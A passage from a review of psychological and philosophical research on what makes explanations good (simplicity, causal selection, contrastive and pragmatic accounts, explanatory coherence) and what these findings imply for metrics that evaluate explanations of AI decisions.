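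Pacer and Lombrozo tested this with two arrangements of alien diseases, a chain and a diamond. In the chain, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes the symptoms. In the diamond, Hummel's disease can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's diseases, which together cause the symptoms. Participants could choose an explanation that began with Hummel's disease, or one in which the patient did not have Hummel's and developed the later disease or diseases independently.

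| Explanation | Causes | Root causes | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, with Hummel's | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Chain, without Hummel's | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Diamond, with Hummel's | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Diamond, without Hummel's | 2 | 2 | 17% |

In the chain, where the explanations had the same number of roots, people split about evenly. In the diamond, they strongly preferred the explanation with more causes and fewer roots. The sample was small because only 36 of 68 participants passed the comprehension checks. Participants might also have assumed that two diseases rarely occur together unless a third causes both, which would mean they were again choosing based on probability.

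A second experiment, with 291 people in the analysis, addressed that objection by showing them 120 aliens and the diseases each one had. In the chain, people's choices matched the frequencies they had seen. In the diamond, they favoured the single root more than the frequencies supported, as if they had given it a starting probability of 0.69. A third experiment varied whether people explained the symptoms before or after estimating the frequencies. When the evidence did not favour the single root, people who had already chosen it had a memory of the evidence that was more distorted in its favour than people who estimated first. So explaining probably contributes to the distorted memory that Lombrozo found.

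The property people call "simplicity" seems to differ from the one that guides their choices. In the second experiment, 25 people justified their choice by its simplicity, and 22 of them had chosen the explanation with fewer causes, not the one with fewer roots. Researchers who ask people to rate how simple an explanation is may therefore not be measuring what guides their preferences.

### A shortcut to probability

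The simplest defence of preferring simpler explanations is that it usually leads to the right answer. If causes are rare and independent, one cause is more likely than two. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested how far people use simplicity to judge probability. They gave 233 adults alien scenarios that gave no frequencies. Some participants rated how probable each explanation was given the symptoms, and the others rated how satisfying it was, both on 100-point scales. All participants then estimated the priors and likelihoods.

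Participants gave the simple explanation a higher prior (33 against 23 on average) and a higher likelihood (81 against 66). After the analysis took these estimates into account, the simple explanation still had an advantage of about 28 points for both probability and satisfaction, so the estimates do not fully explain the preference.

A second study gave another 233 people the priors and likelihoods as numbers, taken from the first group's answers. The remaining advantage of simpler explanations fell to 13 points for probability but only to 24 for satisfaction. When judging probability, people apparently use simplicity as a substitute for a difficult calculation, and do so less when part of the calculation is done for them. Their satisfaction with a simple explanation hardly depends on that difficulty. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that simple explanations may also please people because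 they are easier to process or more elegant, but neither study measured this. The result is a reason to ask raters separately how satisfying an explanation is and how likely it is to be true.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* that people use two opposed rules of thumb. A simple explanation seems more probable before people consider the evidence, but a complex one seems to fit the evidence better. For example, a patient who is sneezing and has a stomach ache might have a cold, which is common but explains the stomach ache poorly. Allergies together with a stomach virus are a rarer combination but explain both symptoms.

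To test this, they asked one group whether they were more likely to meet, at random, a creature with one disease or a creature with two. A second group judged which creature was more likely to develop both symptoms. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to +5 (two diseases), the first group averaged −2.19 and the second +1.41. The scenario included no numbers that could justify either answer.

If this is right, the preference for simplicity should weaken when causes produce their effects only some of the time, because people then also have to judge fit. Johnson and colleagues found a preference of −3.81 when diseases always caused their symptoms, and between −3.00 and −2.48 when they did so less reliably. People still clearly preferred the simple explanation in the less reliable cases. Johnson and colleagues also found a stronger preference for simplicity in explanations of physical systems than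 of social ones.

Johnson and colleagues found that people expect two diseases to produce the symptoms more reliably than one, but Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found the reverse. In a supplementary study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both patterns and traced the difference partly to a few words in the scenario that led people to different assumptions about whether the symptoms occur independently.

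People may also favour simple explanations because they overlook absent causes. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested this with 982 people in total in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, a later preprint accepted at *Memory and Cognition*. In the Treda example, "Tritchet's syndrome" could mean that she has this disease, whatever else she has, or that she has only this disease. On the second reading, its prior probability is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0245, while that of "Morad's disease and a Humel infection, but not Tritchet's syndrome" is 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.0855. Counting the absent diseases makes the complex explanation 3.5 times as likely as the simple one, up from 1.8 times, because only 49 per cent of aliens have neither of the common diseases, while 95 per cent do not have Tritchet's syndrome.

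The experiments in the preprint used explanations that stated which causes were absent. In some scenarios each cause was present in 20 per cent of cases, and in others in 80 per cent. Someone who takes the absences into account should favour the simple explanation by 4 to 1 when causes are rare and the complex one by 4 to 1 when they are common. Participants' answers did not flip in this way and remained biased towards simplicity. The bias shrank when the scenario gave the absences a causal role, for example by making them necessary for the effect. Leaving out absences makes an explanation easier to think about, so this finding is compatible with a preference for whatever takes less effort. But the experiments varied how relevant the absences seemed, not how much effort the task took.

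It is still unclear whether the shortcut makes people more accurate overall. It gives the right answer when causes are rare and the wrong one when they are common, and people seem to adjust for this only partly.

### Explanations from Reddit

All this evidence comes from tasks with a few made-up causes and short, uniform explanations. A decade after Lombrozo's experiments, four researchers studied explanations closer to those in everyday life. They took eight questions about history, law, public health and social policy from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for accessible explanations, and chose three answers to each. Each of 235 people read one of the 24 explanations, said whether it was good, and then rated it on 20 other attributes.

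The researchers expected people to prefer simpler explanations, but people gave higher quality ratings to explanations they rated as more complex (a correlation of .49). To see what kind of complexity mattered, the researchers drew a causal diagram of each explanation and counted its root causes. Quality ratings correlated with both the number of root causes (.64) and the number of words (.60). In the alien diamond, people had preferred fewer root causes, so the two results conflict on that measure.

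Completeness seems to have been part of the attraction, since explanations with noticeable gaps got lower ratings (−.65). The best predictor of quality was internal coherence, or how well the parts of the explanation fit together (.82). External coherence, or how well the explanation fit with what the reader already knew, had a weaker correlation (.47) and no longer predicted quality significantly once the analysis included internal coherence. How well written an explanation seemed also correlated strongly with quality (.79), but standard readability formulas, which score a text by the length of its words and sentences, did not reliably predict quality.

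These correlations come from only 24 texts with about ten readers each, and the texts differed in many ways besides complexity. The result for rated complexity would not be statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing so many attributes. Once the analysis included how well written the text seemed, length no longer predicted quality and the effect of root causes became uncertain.

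The researchers therefore ran an experiment that changed only the number of causes. For each of six questions, they wrote two explanations with no causes in common, then joined them to make a third. One question was why China's population had kept rising despite its one-child policy. The first explanation was that ethnic minorities and rural populations were exempt. The second was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could afford the fines.

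For all six questions, participants rated the joined explanation higher than the separate ones taken together, and 75 of the 90 participants did so on average. The joined explanation was clearly better than the better of the two separate ones for only three questions. But it never did worse, even when it contained more causes than participants had said beforehand that a good answer needed. The experiment found no point at which an explanation became too complex, although it didn't test a very long one.

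A preference for more causes is a problem when the causes are wrong. The Chinese example relied partly on a falling death rate, but the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Readers rating an explanation may assume its claims are true, and an extra false cause can then raise the rating just as a true one would.

In the same preprint, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo list eleven earlier papers on whether people prefer explanations with fewer or more causes. Most report a preference for simplicity in at least some conditions, and the pair summarise only the Reddit study as finding an unqualified preference for complexity. But the list excludes three papers that relied on people's own ratings of complexity, and those mostly found that people prefer more complex explanations. Whether the evidence favours simplicity therefore depends partly on how complexity is measured.

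### Finding a cause and accounting for an event

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the task. A doctor who knows the symptoms has to judge how probable a set of causes is, P(causes | event). Adding a cause cannot raise this probability, because it adds a claim that could be false. A reader who wants to know why an event happened may care more about how strongly the causes lead to it, P(event | causes). Adding a cause that contributes to the event raises this probability. The Reddit researchers suggest that their participants wanted enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. This is close to the second of Johnson and colleagues' two rules of thumb, that complex explanations fit the evidence better.

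In the alien task, one disease guaranteed the symptoms, so a further cause could not improve the explanation. Participants could have chosen Tritchet's syndrome plus a second, unnecessary disease. A few people in Lombrozo's experiments chose such an option or another odd one, but their justifications showed that none had meant to. By contrast, no single cause guarantees that China's population will rise, and people welcomed extra causes in that case.

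The arrangement of causes and effects also matters. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment in which 544 adults each read one simple and one complex explanation. The preference for simplicity was strongest when two independent effects could be explained by either one cause or two, as in Treda's case. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect. When either cause alone could have produced that effect, people preferred the explanation that gave both. When the researchers stated probabilities that were equal for the two explanations, the preference for simplicity weakened, and the preference for complexity sometimes reversed. These preferences therefore partly reflect the probabilities people assume when none are stated.

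Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose instead that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They wrote four short stories, each in a short version with one detail and a long version with three. One story is about a university having a great year. The short version mentions only a national ranking, and the long version adds the success of its graduates and the strength of its new students. On a nine-point scale, 286 people judged that a satisfying explanation would need a complexity of 5.59 for the long versions and 4.95 for the short ones.

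This difference is reliable but small, and it concerns what people expected to find satisfying before they had seen any explanation. Lim and Oppenheimer report the same pattern when people wrote explanations and when they judged finished ones. They also asked new participants to rate the complexity of the questions in the second Reddit experiment. The original participants had wanted more complex answers to the questions that the new participants rated as more complex. Complexity matching can therefore explain part of the gap between the results for aliens and for Chinese demography, but the two kinds of study also differ in their tasks, their causal structures and the certainty of the effects. No experiment has varied all of these together.

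### What a count of features leaves out

Sparsity counts the features in an explanation, whether or not they share a root cause. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that both her balance and her income were too low. If her low income caused her low balance, the explanation has one root cause. It has two if her income is modest and her balance is low because she paid for a new roof last month. The sparsity score is 2 in both cases because the formula doesn't account for how features affect one another. The experiments with the diamond suggest that people would find these explanations different.

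The count also doesn't measure how easy an explanation is to read. One feature called "revolving credit utilisation" may be harder to read than "income" and "age" together. The readability formulas in the Reddit study show that even a better measure of reading difficulty might not track whether people think an explanation is good.

These experiments don't support subtracting a fixed penalty from a metric's score for each extra feature or word, because the effect of an addition varies in size and even in direction. One extra disease made Treda's diagnosis less attractive, while one extra reason usually made the answer about China more attractive. Adjusting the penalty to the complexity of the event would in principle be better, but Lim and Oppenheimer's results suggest only a slight adjustment, because tripling the number of details moved the desired complexity by 0.64 points out of nine.

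None of these studies used explanations of AI decisions, where there is reason to expect the case for citing few causes to be weaker. A doctor who names two diseases is more likely to be wrong than one who names a single disease, because the patient may not have both. The bank's applicant, however, already knows her balance, income and age, so mentioning another of them does not add a doubtful claim about her circumstances. She cannot check whether the model used that feature, but a shorter list is no more likely to be accurate about this if it leaves out something that mattered.

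## Which causes do people want to hear about, and does usefulness decide?

A sparsity score is the same whichever cause an explanation names, but people care which one they hear. A forest fire started by a dropped match depends on the oxygen in the air as much as on the match, yet someone who asks how the fire started will not be happy with the answer "oxygen". An event has many true causes, and people cite only a few of them. Philosophers call this the problem of causal selection, which is also the title of a 1988 chapter by Germund Hesslow.

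Some philosophers thought the way people select causes was too arbitrary to study. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward quotes David Lewis, an influential theorist of causation, who had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". Woodward thinks Lewis exaggerated, because experiments have since found regular patterns in what people select. In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall notes that since John Stuart Mill most writers have expected only a *pragmatic* account of causal selection, one that depends on the people involved and their circumstances. She looks for a more principled account in a trade-off between abstraction and stability.

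### Rather than what?

The question partly determines which causes people select. If explanations are contrastive, as Miller holds, the alternative someone has in mind rules out many causes. When the refused applicant compares herself with a colleague on the same salary, her income cannot be the answer, because they both earn the same.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, turned this idea into a procedure. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a design for software agents that choose actions by comparing stored goals, conditions and preferences. In his example, an agent takes its own staff card and gets coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation for taking the card has six parts:

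- the agent had the goal of getting kitchen coffee
- a staff card was available
- its own card was available
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office
- it ranks kitchen coffee above coffee from a shop
- it ranks using its own card above borrowing one

Suppose someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's. Four parts of the explanation can be left out because they would apply equally to borrowing a card. The other two are that its own card was available and that it ranks using that card above borrowing.

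Winikoff ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated agents. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same length however long the full ones became. Any metric that rewards brevity will therefore favour contrastive explanations, and more strongly as the agent gets more complicated.

### The unusual cause

The forest fire needed both the match and the oxygen, so contrasting fire with no fire does not single out either as the cause. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) trace the usual explanation of how people choose between such causes to a 1986 paper by Hilton and Slugoski, who found that people's judgements depend on what is normal. Oxygen is always in the air, so nobody mentions it. If people struck matches all day in a place that almost never had oxygen, and a fire broke out on the one day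 it did, they should name the oxygen.

People also reason this way when they imagine how an event might not have happened. Miller describes experiments by Kahneman and Tversky about a Mr Jones, who dies in a car accident that had several necessary causes. When participants imagined the accident not happening, they tended to change something unusual about the day, though not simply the least probable event. When the task focused on the teenage driver who hit Mr Jones, they more often changed what the driver had done.

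"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Icard and colleagues recount a study in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her without one when she needs to write down a message. Professors and assistants both usually take pens. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem if the rules allow only assistants to take them, but are less inclined to say so if the rules allow both groups to.

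Icard and colleagues varied both the rule and the causal structure in their first experiment. Each participant read one of four short stories about Billy and Suzy. In one story, both enter a room and a motion detector goes off. Depending on the version, Billy was or wasn't supposed to be there, and it took one person or two to set off the detector. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment used new stories in which a factor was statistically usual or unusual. The analyses included 426 people in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

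| Kind of norm | What the outcome needed | Agreement when the factor broke the norm | Agreement when it followed the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ought to happen | Both factors | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| What ought to happen | Either factor | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| What usually happens | Both factors | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| What usually happens | Either factor | 3.89 | 4.67 |

People saw the abnormal factor as more of a cause when the outcome needed both factors, and as less of one when either would have been enough. This reversal counts against the simplest rival explanation, that people call Billy the cause when they want to blame him. A wish to blame him should raise his rating in both cases. Blame may still play some part, since the increase was smaller in the one story where the outcome was good.

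Icard and colleagues had predicted the reversal from a formula for the strength of a cause *C*:

strength = P(*C* absent) × necessity + P(*C* present) × sufficiency

Necessity is whether the outcome would have failed without *C* on this occasion, and sufficiency is how reliably *C* would produce the outcome if the other factor varied. The probabilities stand for how readily people imagine *C* being absent or present, which depends on how normal *C* is. Suppose the other factor is present half the time. If the outcome needs both factors, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0.5. A rare cause with a probability of 0.1 then has a strength of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, while a common one with a probability of 0.9 has a strength of 0.55. If either factor is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the rare cause has a strength of 0.1 and the common one has 0.9.

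The formula also implies that the effect of one factor's abnormality depends on how abnormal the other is. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) reports robust evidence for this interaction from tests with 1,000 people on moral norms and 3,000 on norms about how devices should function.

In these experiments, people judged to what extent something was a cause, which is not quite the same as judging which explanation is better. Woodward reports largely the same results from a later study in which people chose between two "because" statements. He adds that other wordings can give different results, so the pattern is specific to a particular kind of question about causes.

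In the bank example, the findings suggest that an applicant refused by two models will want different reasons from them if the models use different rules. Suppose she has a low balance, which is common, and a missed payment, which is rare. She would probably prefer to hear about the missed payment if the model refuses only people with both problems, and about the balance if either problem is enough for a refusal.

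### When people want both causes

When people compare two cases, they do not always attribute the outcome only to the factor that differs. In earlier studies, Beller and others told people that a piece of coal sinks in water while a piece of wood floats, then asked whether the wood or the water was responsible for the floating. Most chose the wood. Wang and Zhu (2019), in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, suspected that offering only these two options had forced this answer, since floating depends on both the weight of the wood and the buoyancy of the water.

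In one study, 80 Chinese students were given a problem about an unmanned sailboat. Half of them learned that the boat had reached one place when only the current moved it, and another when a wind blew as well. They were asked why it reached the second place rather than the first. Only the wind differed between the two trips, but just 15 per cent chose the wind alone. Another 75 per cent chose the current and the wind together, and the remaining 10 per cent chose those two and the boat. Among the students who weren't told about the windless trip, 77.5 per cent chose the current and the wind together, so the contrast made hardly any difference.

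A second experiment replaced the sailboat with brief statements that described no mechanism, for example that a stone does not dissolve in water but a piece of salt does. Most participants again preferred the joint answer.

Wang and Zhu conclude that people want causes that are sufficient for the effect. This fits the Reddit study, whose participants seemed to want enough causes to make an event look inevitable. It also fits how few students added the boat, which contributed nothing further. But the sailboat problem stated that both forces affected the boat, and ticking the longer answer took no more effort than ticking the shorter one. In conversation, a speaker has to put each extra cause into words, and a listener has to take it in.

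The results therefore don't rule out that contrast matters when brevity has some value, but they are evidence against a metric that automatically gives its best score to the single factor that differs.

### Explaining a pancake robot

Winikoff tested his shorter explanations on people, using three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. After removing people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers about trust, he analysed 104 responses.

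At the end of the survey, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. The groups that had received explanations also rated their quality and judged whether the level of detail was right. Neither measure differed significantly in any scenario.

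Trust did differ, and was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations it was 3.0 and 3.17 (another passage of the paper swaps these two figures, but they are lower either way). With no explanation the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, and trust did not differ significantly from that in either of the other groups.

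In the two scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, those who received it were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who received no explanation. A designer who wanted users to trust the system would therefore have done better to give no explanation than to give the one people preferred. Neither preference nor confidence measures whether users understood the system, and greater trust is desirable only if the system is trustworthy. The quality ratings showed no detectable difference, but with about 35 people in each group, this is weak evidence that there was none.

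The third scenario helps explain the mixed preferences. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, because that was equally true for tossing. Winikoff suggests that participants had not thought of tossing. If they were wondering why the robot flipped the pancake just then, the explanation omitted the reason they wanted.

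### An answer to someone

The pancake explanation failed because it answered the wrong question. In the early 1980s, Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein developed *pragmatic* theories of explanation, which start from the relation between an answer and the person who asked. Van Fraassen argued that the context of a why-question determines which alternatives the person has in mind and what kind of reason counts as relevant.

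*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats an example van Fraassen took from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. After a fatal carriage accident, a physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake block, and a town planner as the tall shrubs at the corner. All four explanations can be right, and each is useful to a different audience.

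What the listener already knows also matters. A friend who asks Alice why she is tanned will probably be content with "I was just in Rome", because he can infer that she got the tan from the sun there. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, or already knew she had been there, he will still be puzzled.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen never said what makes a reason relevant. Without a limit on what counts as relevant, anything could explain anything. Harding and colleagues answer by requiring that "because" statements give information about causes, and by using the listener's goals to compare those statements. Achinstein had likewise distinguished an "illocutionary" evaluation, which judges an explanation as an act of communication. Harding and colleagues add a formula for making that evaluation.

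### From listener to speaker and back

In their model, a listener has asked why something happened, and a speaker knows the answer and wants to help. The listener has a prior probability for each causal situation he considers possible, a set of actions to choose from, and a reward for each action in each situation.

In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and he thinks it equally likely that this did or did not contribute. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time to name only one cause. Bob will then apologise either for being late or for both things, and he gets a reward of 1 for the right apology and −1 for the wrong one. Charlie does not actually mind about the birthday.

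**The literal listener** takes a statement at face value. He rules out every situation in which the statement would be false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

P₀(situation | statement) ∝ prior(situation) × (1 if the statement is true there, otherwise 0)

A literal Bob can tell the two situations apart if he hears "Because you forgot the birthday," which is true in only one of them, but not if he hears "Because you were late," which is true in both.

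**The speaker** works out what the literal listener would do after each statement and what reward he would get in the actual situation. She chooses the statement with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any effort needed to say or understand it. Alice cites Bob's lateness because the birthday did not matter, and mentioning it would lead him to the wrong apology. If the birthday had mattered, she would mention it because that would raise his reward from 0 to 1.

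**The pragmatic listener** asks why the speaker chose this statement over the others:

P(situation | statement) ∝ prior(situation) × P(speaker chooses the statement in that situation)

A pragmatic Bob reasons that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered. When he hears "because you were late", he concludes that the birthday did not matter and apologises only for being late.

**Goodness** is how much better the pragmatic listener does with the explanation than without it:

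goodness = Σ P(action | statement) × reward(action) − Σ P(action | no statement) × reward(action)

Each sum covers all the actions open to Bob. Without an explanation, he is equally likely to make either apology, so his average reward is 0. With Alice's explanation, he makes the right one and gets 1, so the goodness is 1, even though she named a cause he already knew about.

This formula calculates the expected reward over the listener's possible actions, using the rewards of the actual situation. The listener's beliefs affect the result only by making some actions more likely than others. This matters when the listener is still uncertain after the explanation.

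### A boiler with two possible faults

Suppose a boiler has stopped, and its owner thinks a broken pump and a stuck valve are equally likely. The right repair is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. Without more information, she picks each repair half the time, which gives her an expected value of 5.

An engineer tells her, truthfully, that the boiler stopped because the water pressure fell. A pressure drop is nine times as likely with a broken pump as with a stuck valve, so her probability that the pump is broken rises to 0.9. By her own beliefs, repairing the pump is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and her expected utility has risen from 5 to 9.

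Harding and colleagues' formula gives a slightly different gain. If she always takes the action that looks best, she repairs the pump. When the pump is broken, she gets 10 and the goodness is 10 − 5 = 5. When a stuck valve made the pressure fall, which is rare, she gets 0 and the goodness is −5, although the engineer told the truth. With nine broken pumps for every stuck valve, her average reward is 9, so the two calculations agree on average as long as her beliefs match the real frequencies.

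Suppose the engineer says instead that the boiler stopped because its safety switch cut the power, and that either fault would have tripped the switch. The statement is true and names a real cause, but it leaves the two faults equally likely, so its goodness is 0. A metric that checked only whether the explanation was faithful to the boiler could give it the top score.

The value of the statement about water pressure also depends on who hears it. In each of these cases, the pump is broken:

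| Listener | Reward without the statement | Reward with it | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who thinks both faults equally likely | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Mechanic who already suspects the pump | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Owner who can replace only the valve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Harding and colleagues show that two statements can be equally informative without being equally useful. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, wonders whether to replace it. He considers four possibilities equally likely: the fire needed only the thatch, only the drought, both, or either one. "Because of the thatch" rules out one possibility and "because of the drought" rules out another. He therefore learns the same amount from each, but only the statement about the thatch bears on his decision.

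In their figures, replacing the roof is always worth 0, while keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. Suppose the drought and the thatch were both necessary for the fire, and Bob takes statements literally and usually, but not always, chooses the action that looks better. Under their rule for such a listener, with its rationality parameter set to 1, the probability that he replaces the roof is 62 per cent if he hears nothing, 73 per cent if he hears about the thatch, and 58 per cent if he hears about the drought. The drought explanation is true, but it leaves him slightly worse off than hearing nothing.

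### Do people judge by usefulness?

Harding and colleagues support the model by deriving patterns that other researchers had already found, including the results on abnormal causes. They report no experiment of their own. To derive these patterns, they consider a speaker who does not know the listener's goals. They assume that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in similar cases, and they score each cause by how often changing it would change the outcome in those cases.

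Suppose 20 per cent of houses in a region are thatched and there is a drought 80 per cent of the time. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, or 80 per cent of the time, while ending the drought makes a difference only for the 20 per cent of houses that are thatched. The speaker should therefore cite the thatch, the unusual cause. If either is enough for a fire, changing the roof makes a difference only during the 20 per cent of the time without a drought, while ending the drought makes a difference for the 80 per cent of houses without thatch. The speaker should then cite the drought, the usual cause. Both answers match the direction of the results in Icard and colleagues' experiments.

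The match does not prove much, because the formula based on necessity and sufficiency predicts the same reversal without including a listener. Woodward finds that each account fits a large part of the evidence. In at least one case where their predictions differ, he thinks the account based on useful interventions does better. He also warns that people's choices fit such goals imperfectly. If the aim is to know where to intervene, people sometimes single out a cause they should not, or fail to single out one they should.

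Harding and colleagues cite experiments on what listeners infer from a speaker's choice of cause. People who knew which cause was normal could work out whether the outcome had needed both causes or only one, and people who knew how many were needed could work out which cause was normal. These results support the model's claim that listeners learn from what a speaker chose to say, but they do not show that listeners think an explanation is better when it helps them more.

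A more direct test would keep the causes and their frequencies fixed and change only the listener's goal. If usefulness decides which explanation people prefer, their preference should change with that goal. Harding and colleagues cite a 2024 conference paper by Lara Kirfel and others, including all three of them. According to its title, explanations communicate optimal interventions. Even if speakers choose their words in this way, listeners may rate explanations by other standards. Participants in the Reddit study rated explanations of history and public policy without having any decision to make, and coherence was the best predictor of their ratings. Researchers can use the model to describe such readers by assigning them very general goals, but the more freely researchers can choose the goals, the harder it is to find evidence against the theory.

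### Useful falsehoods

The formula measures how well the listener does after hearing a statement but does not require the statement to be true, which matters for AI. Suppose a stone jammed the boiler's pump, but the engineer says that the pump rusted. The owner replaces the pump and gets her 10, as if she had heard the truth. The literal listener assumes that statements are true, so the speaker could choose a false one that leads to the right action. Harding and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

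One reply is that falsehoods stop being useful when the listener has more than one decision to make. The owner may later have to choose between a rust-proof pump and a filter that keeps stones out, and the false explanation would lead her to the wrong one. The model can include this because it allows a weighted sum of rewards over several decisions. But a false detail lowers that sum only if it affects a decision that someone has thought to include.

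It seems better to require truth separately and use usefulness to compare the explanations that meet that requirement. Harding and colleagues treat causation similarly, since they don't count a statement as an explanation if it gives no causal information, however helpful it is. For an AI system, a true explanation must be faithful to the model, and users can't tell whether it is faithful from the fact that it helped them. The random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, for example, were useful to people but gave no information about how the system worked.

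Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose that language models should give professionals reasons that fit their work and, where appropriate, put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm. They draw on fieldwork with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts. A nurse may well get more from a clinical reason than from a list of feature scores. But if the system recommended a dose for some other reason, a plausible clinical explanation could lead her to trust the recommendation when she should overrule it. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is an open question.

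### What a metric would need to know

To compute goodness, a researcher needs the explanation, the facts, and the listener's prior, available actions and rewards. Metrics with no term for the listener omit the last three, so their scores don't depend on whether the applicant already knew her balance was the problem or whether she can save another $10,000.

They also don't measure what she infers from what an explanation leaves out. If the bank tells her only that her balance was too low, she may reason as Bob did and conclude that her income was fine. That inference is sound when a helpful speaker has chosen the most useful cause, but risky when software has dropped every feature but one to improve a sparsity score, because the missing features may have mattered too.

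An explanation's usefulness also depends on how it describes a feature. Harding and colleagues give the example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. "Because the target is scarlet" is true, but a listener may take it to mean that the pigeon would ignore crimson. "Because it is red" avoids this mistake. Similarly, "because your balance was $4,000" and "because your balance was below $14,000" both cite the applicant's balance, but only the second gives her something to aim for, provided that the model does approve people like her above that amount.

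A researcher could design a metric for a typical listener. When the listener's goals are unknown, Harding and colleagues score a cause by how often changing it would change the outcome. Calculating this score requires only a causal model and the frequencies of the causes. For the bank, software could estimate it by changing one feature at a time across many applicants. But the calculation would still assume that the reader can change every feature, so the software might recommend telling the applicant about her age, which she cannot change.

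A system could get some of the missing information by asking the user. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative they have in mind, so that someone wondering about the timing isn't told why a robot didn't toss a pancake. A bank could likewise ask an applicant whether she wants to reapply or contest the decision, and choose the explanation accordingly.

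## Do people prefer explanations that fit what they already believe?

A listener's beliefs affect how useful an explanation is to her, and she may also judge its quality by them. If the bank told the refused applicant that her age had counted against her, she would probably doubt it, because she cannot see why being 32 would make anyone a bad borrower. Psychologists usually discuss this as coherence, which can mean either that an explanation fits what the listener already believed or that its parts fit together. "Your savings are low because you have been out of work" is coherent in the second sense, but it will not convince an applicant who has never lost a job.

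### Coherence as a network

Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, proposed that people accept a hypothesis if it coheres better overall than its competitors. He meant the theory to cover both science and everyday reasoning, and applied it to Darwin's argument for evolution and to legal cases. He later revised the seven principles behind it, and Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives them roughly as follows:

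1. *Symmetry.* If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for incoherence.
2. *Explanation.* A hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with any other hypotheses that help to explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
3. *Analogy.* Similar hypotheses that explain similar things cohere.
4. *Data priority.* Observations have some acceptability of their own.
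5. *Contradiction.* Propositions that contradict each other incohere.
6. *Competition.* Two hypotheses that explain the same thing incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
7. *Acceptability.* How acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with all the others. A hypothesis that explains only a little of the relevant evidence loses acceptability if much of the rest is unexplained.

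Thagard's program ECHO turns these principles into a network. Each proposition is a node with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Positive links join nodes that cohere and negative links join nodes that incohere. A special node, fixed at 1, activates the observations, which in turn activate the hypotheses that explain them. At each step, a node adds up its input and updates itself:

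net = Σ (link weight × activation of the linked node)

new activation = old × (1 − decay) + net × (1 − old), if net is positive

new activation = old × (1 − decay) + net × (old + 1), otherwise

Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) tested this theory. Their explanations for Cheryl's symptoms included pregnancy, the three narrow causes together, and narrow causes on their own, each of which accounted for only one symptom. People favoured pregnancy, as ECHO would predict. In a network with Thagard's usual settings (0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and 0.05 for decay), pregnancy gets support from all three symptoms and competes with each narrow cause. The activations settle at about 0.70 for pregnancy and −0.29 for each narrow cause.

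Read and Marcus-Newhall's comparison is good evidence that people like one cause that explains a lot, but it does not test fit with prior belief, because it did not depend on participants holding different beliefs about Cheryl or pregnancy. The experiments with alien diseases deliberately exclude prior knowledge. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) cautions against applying such findings to real medical apps, whose users often know something about the illness.

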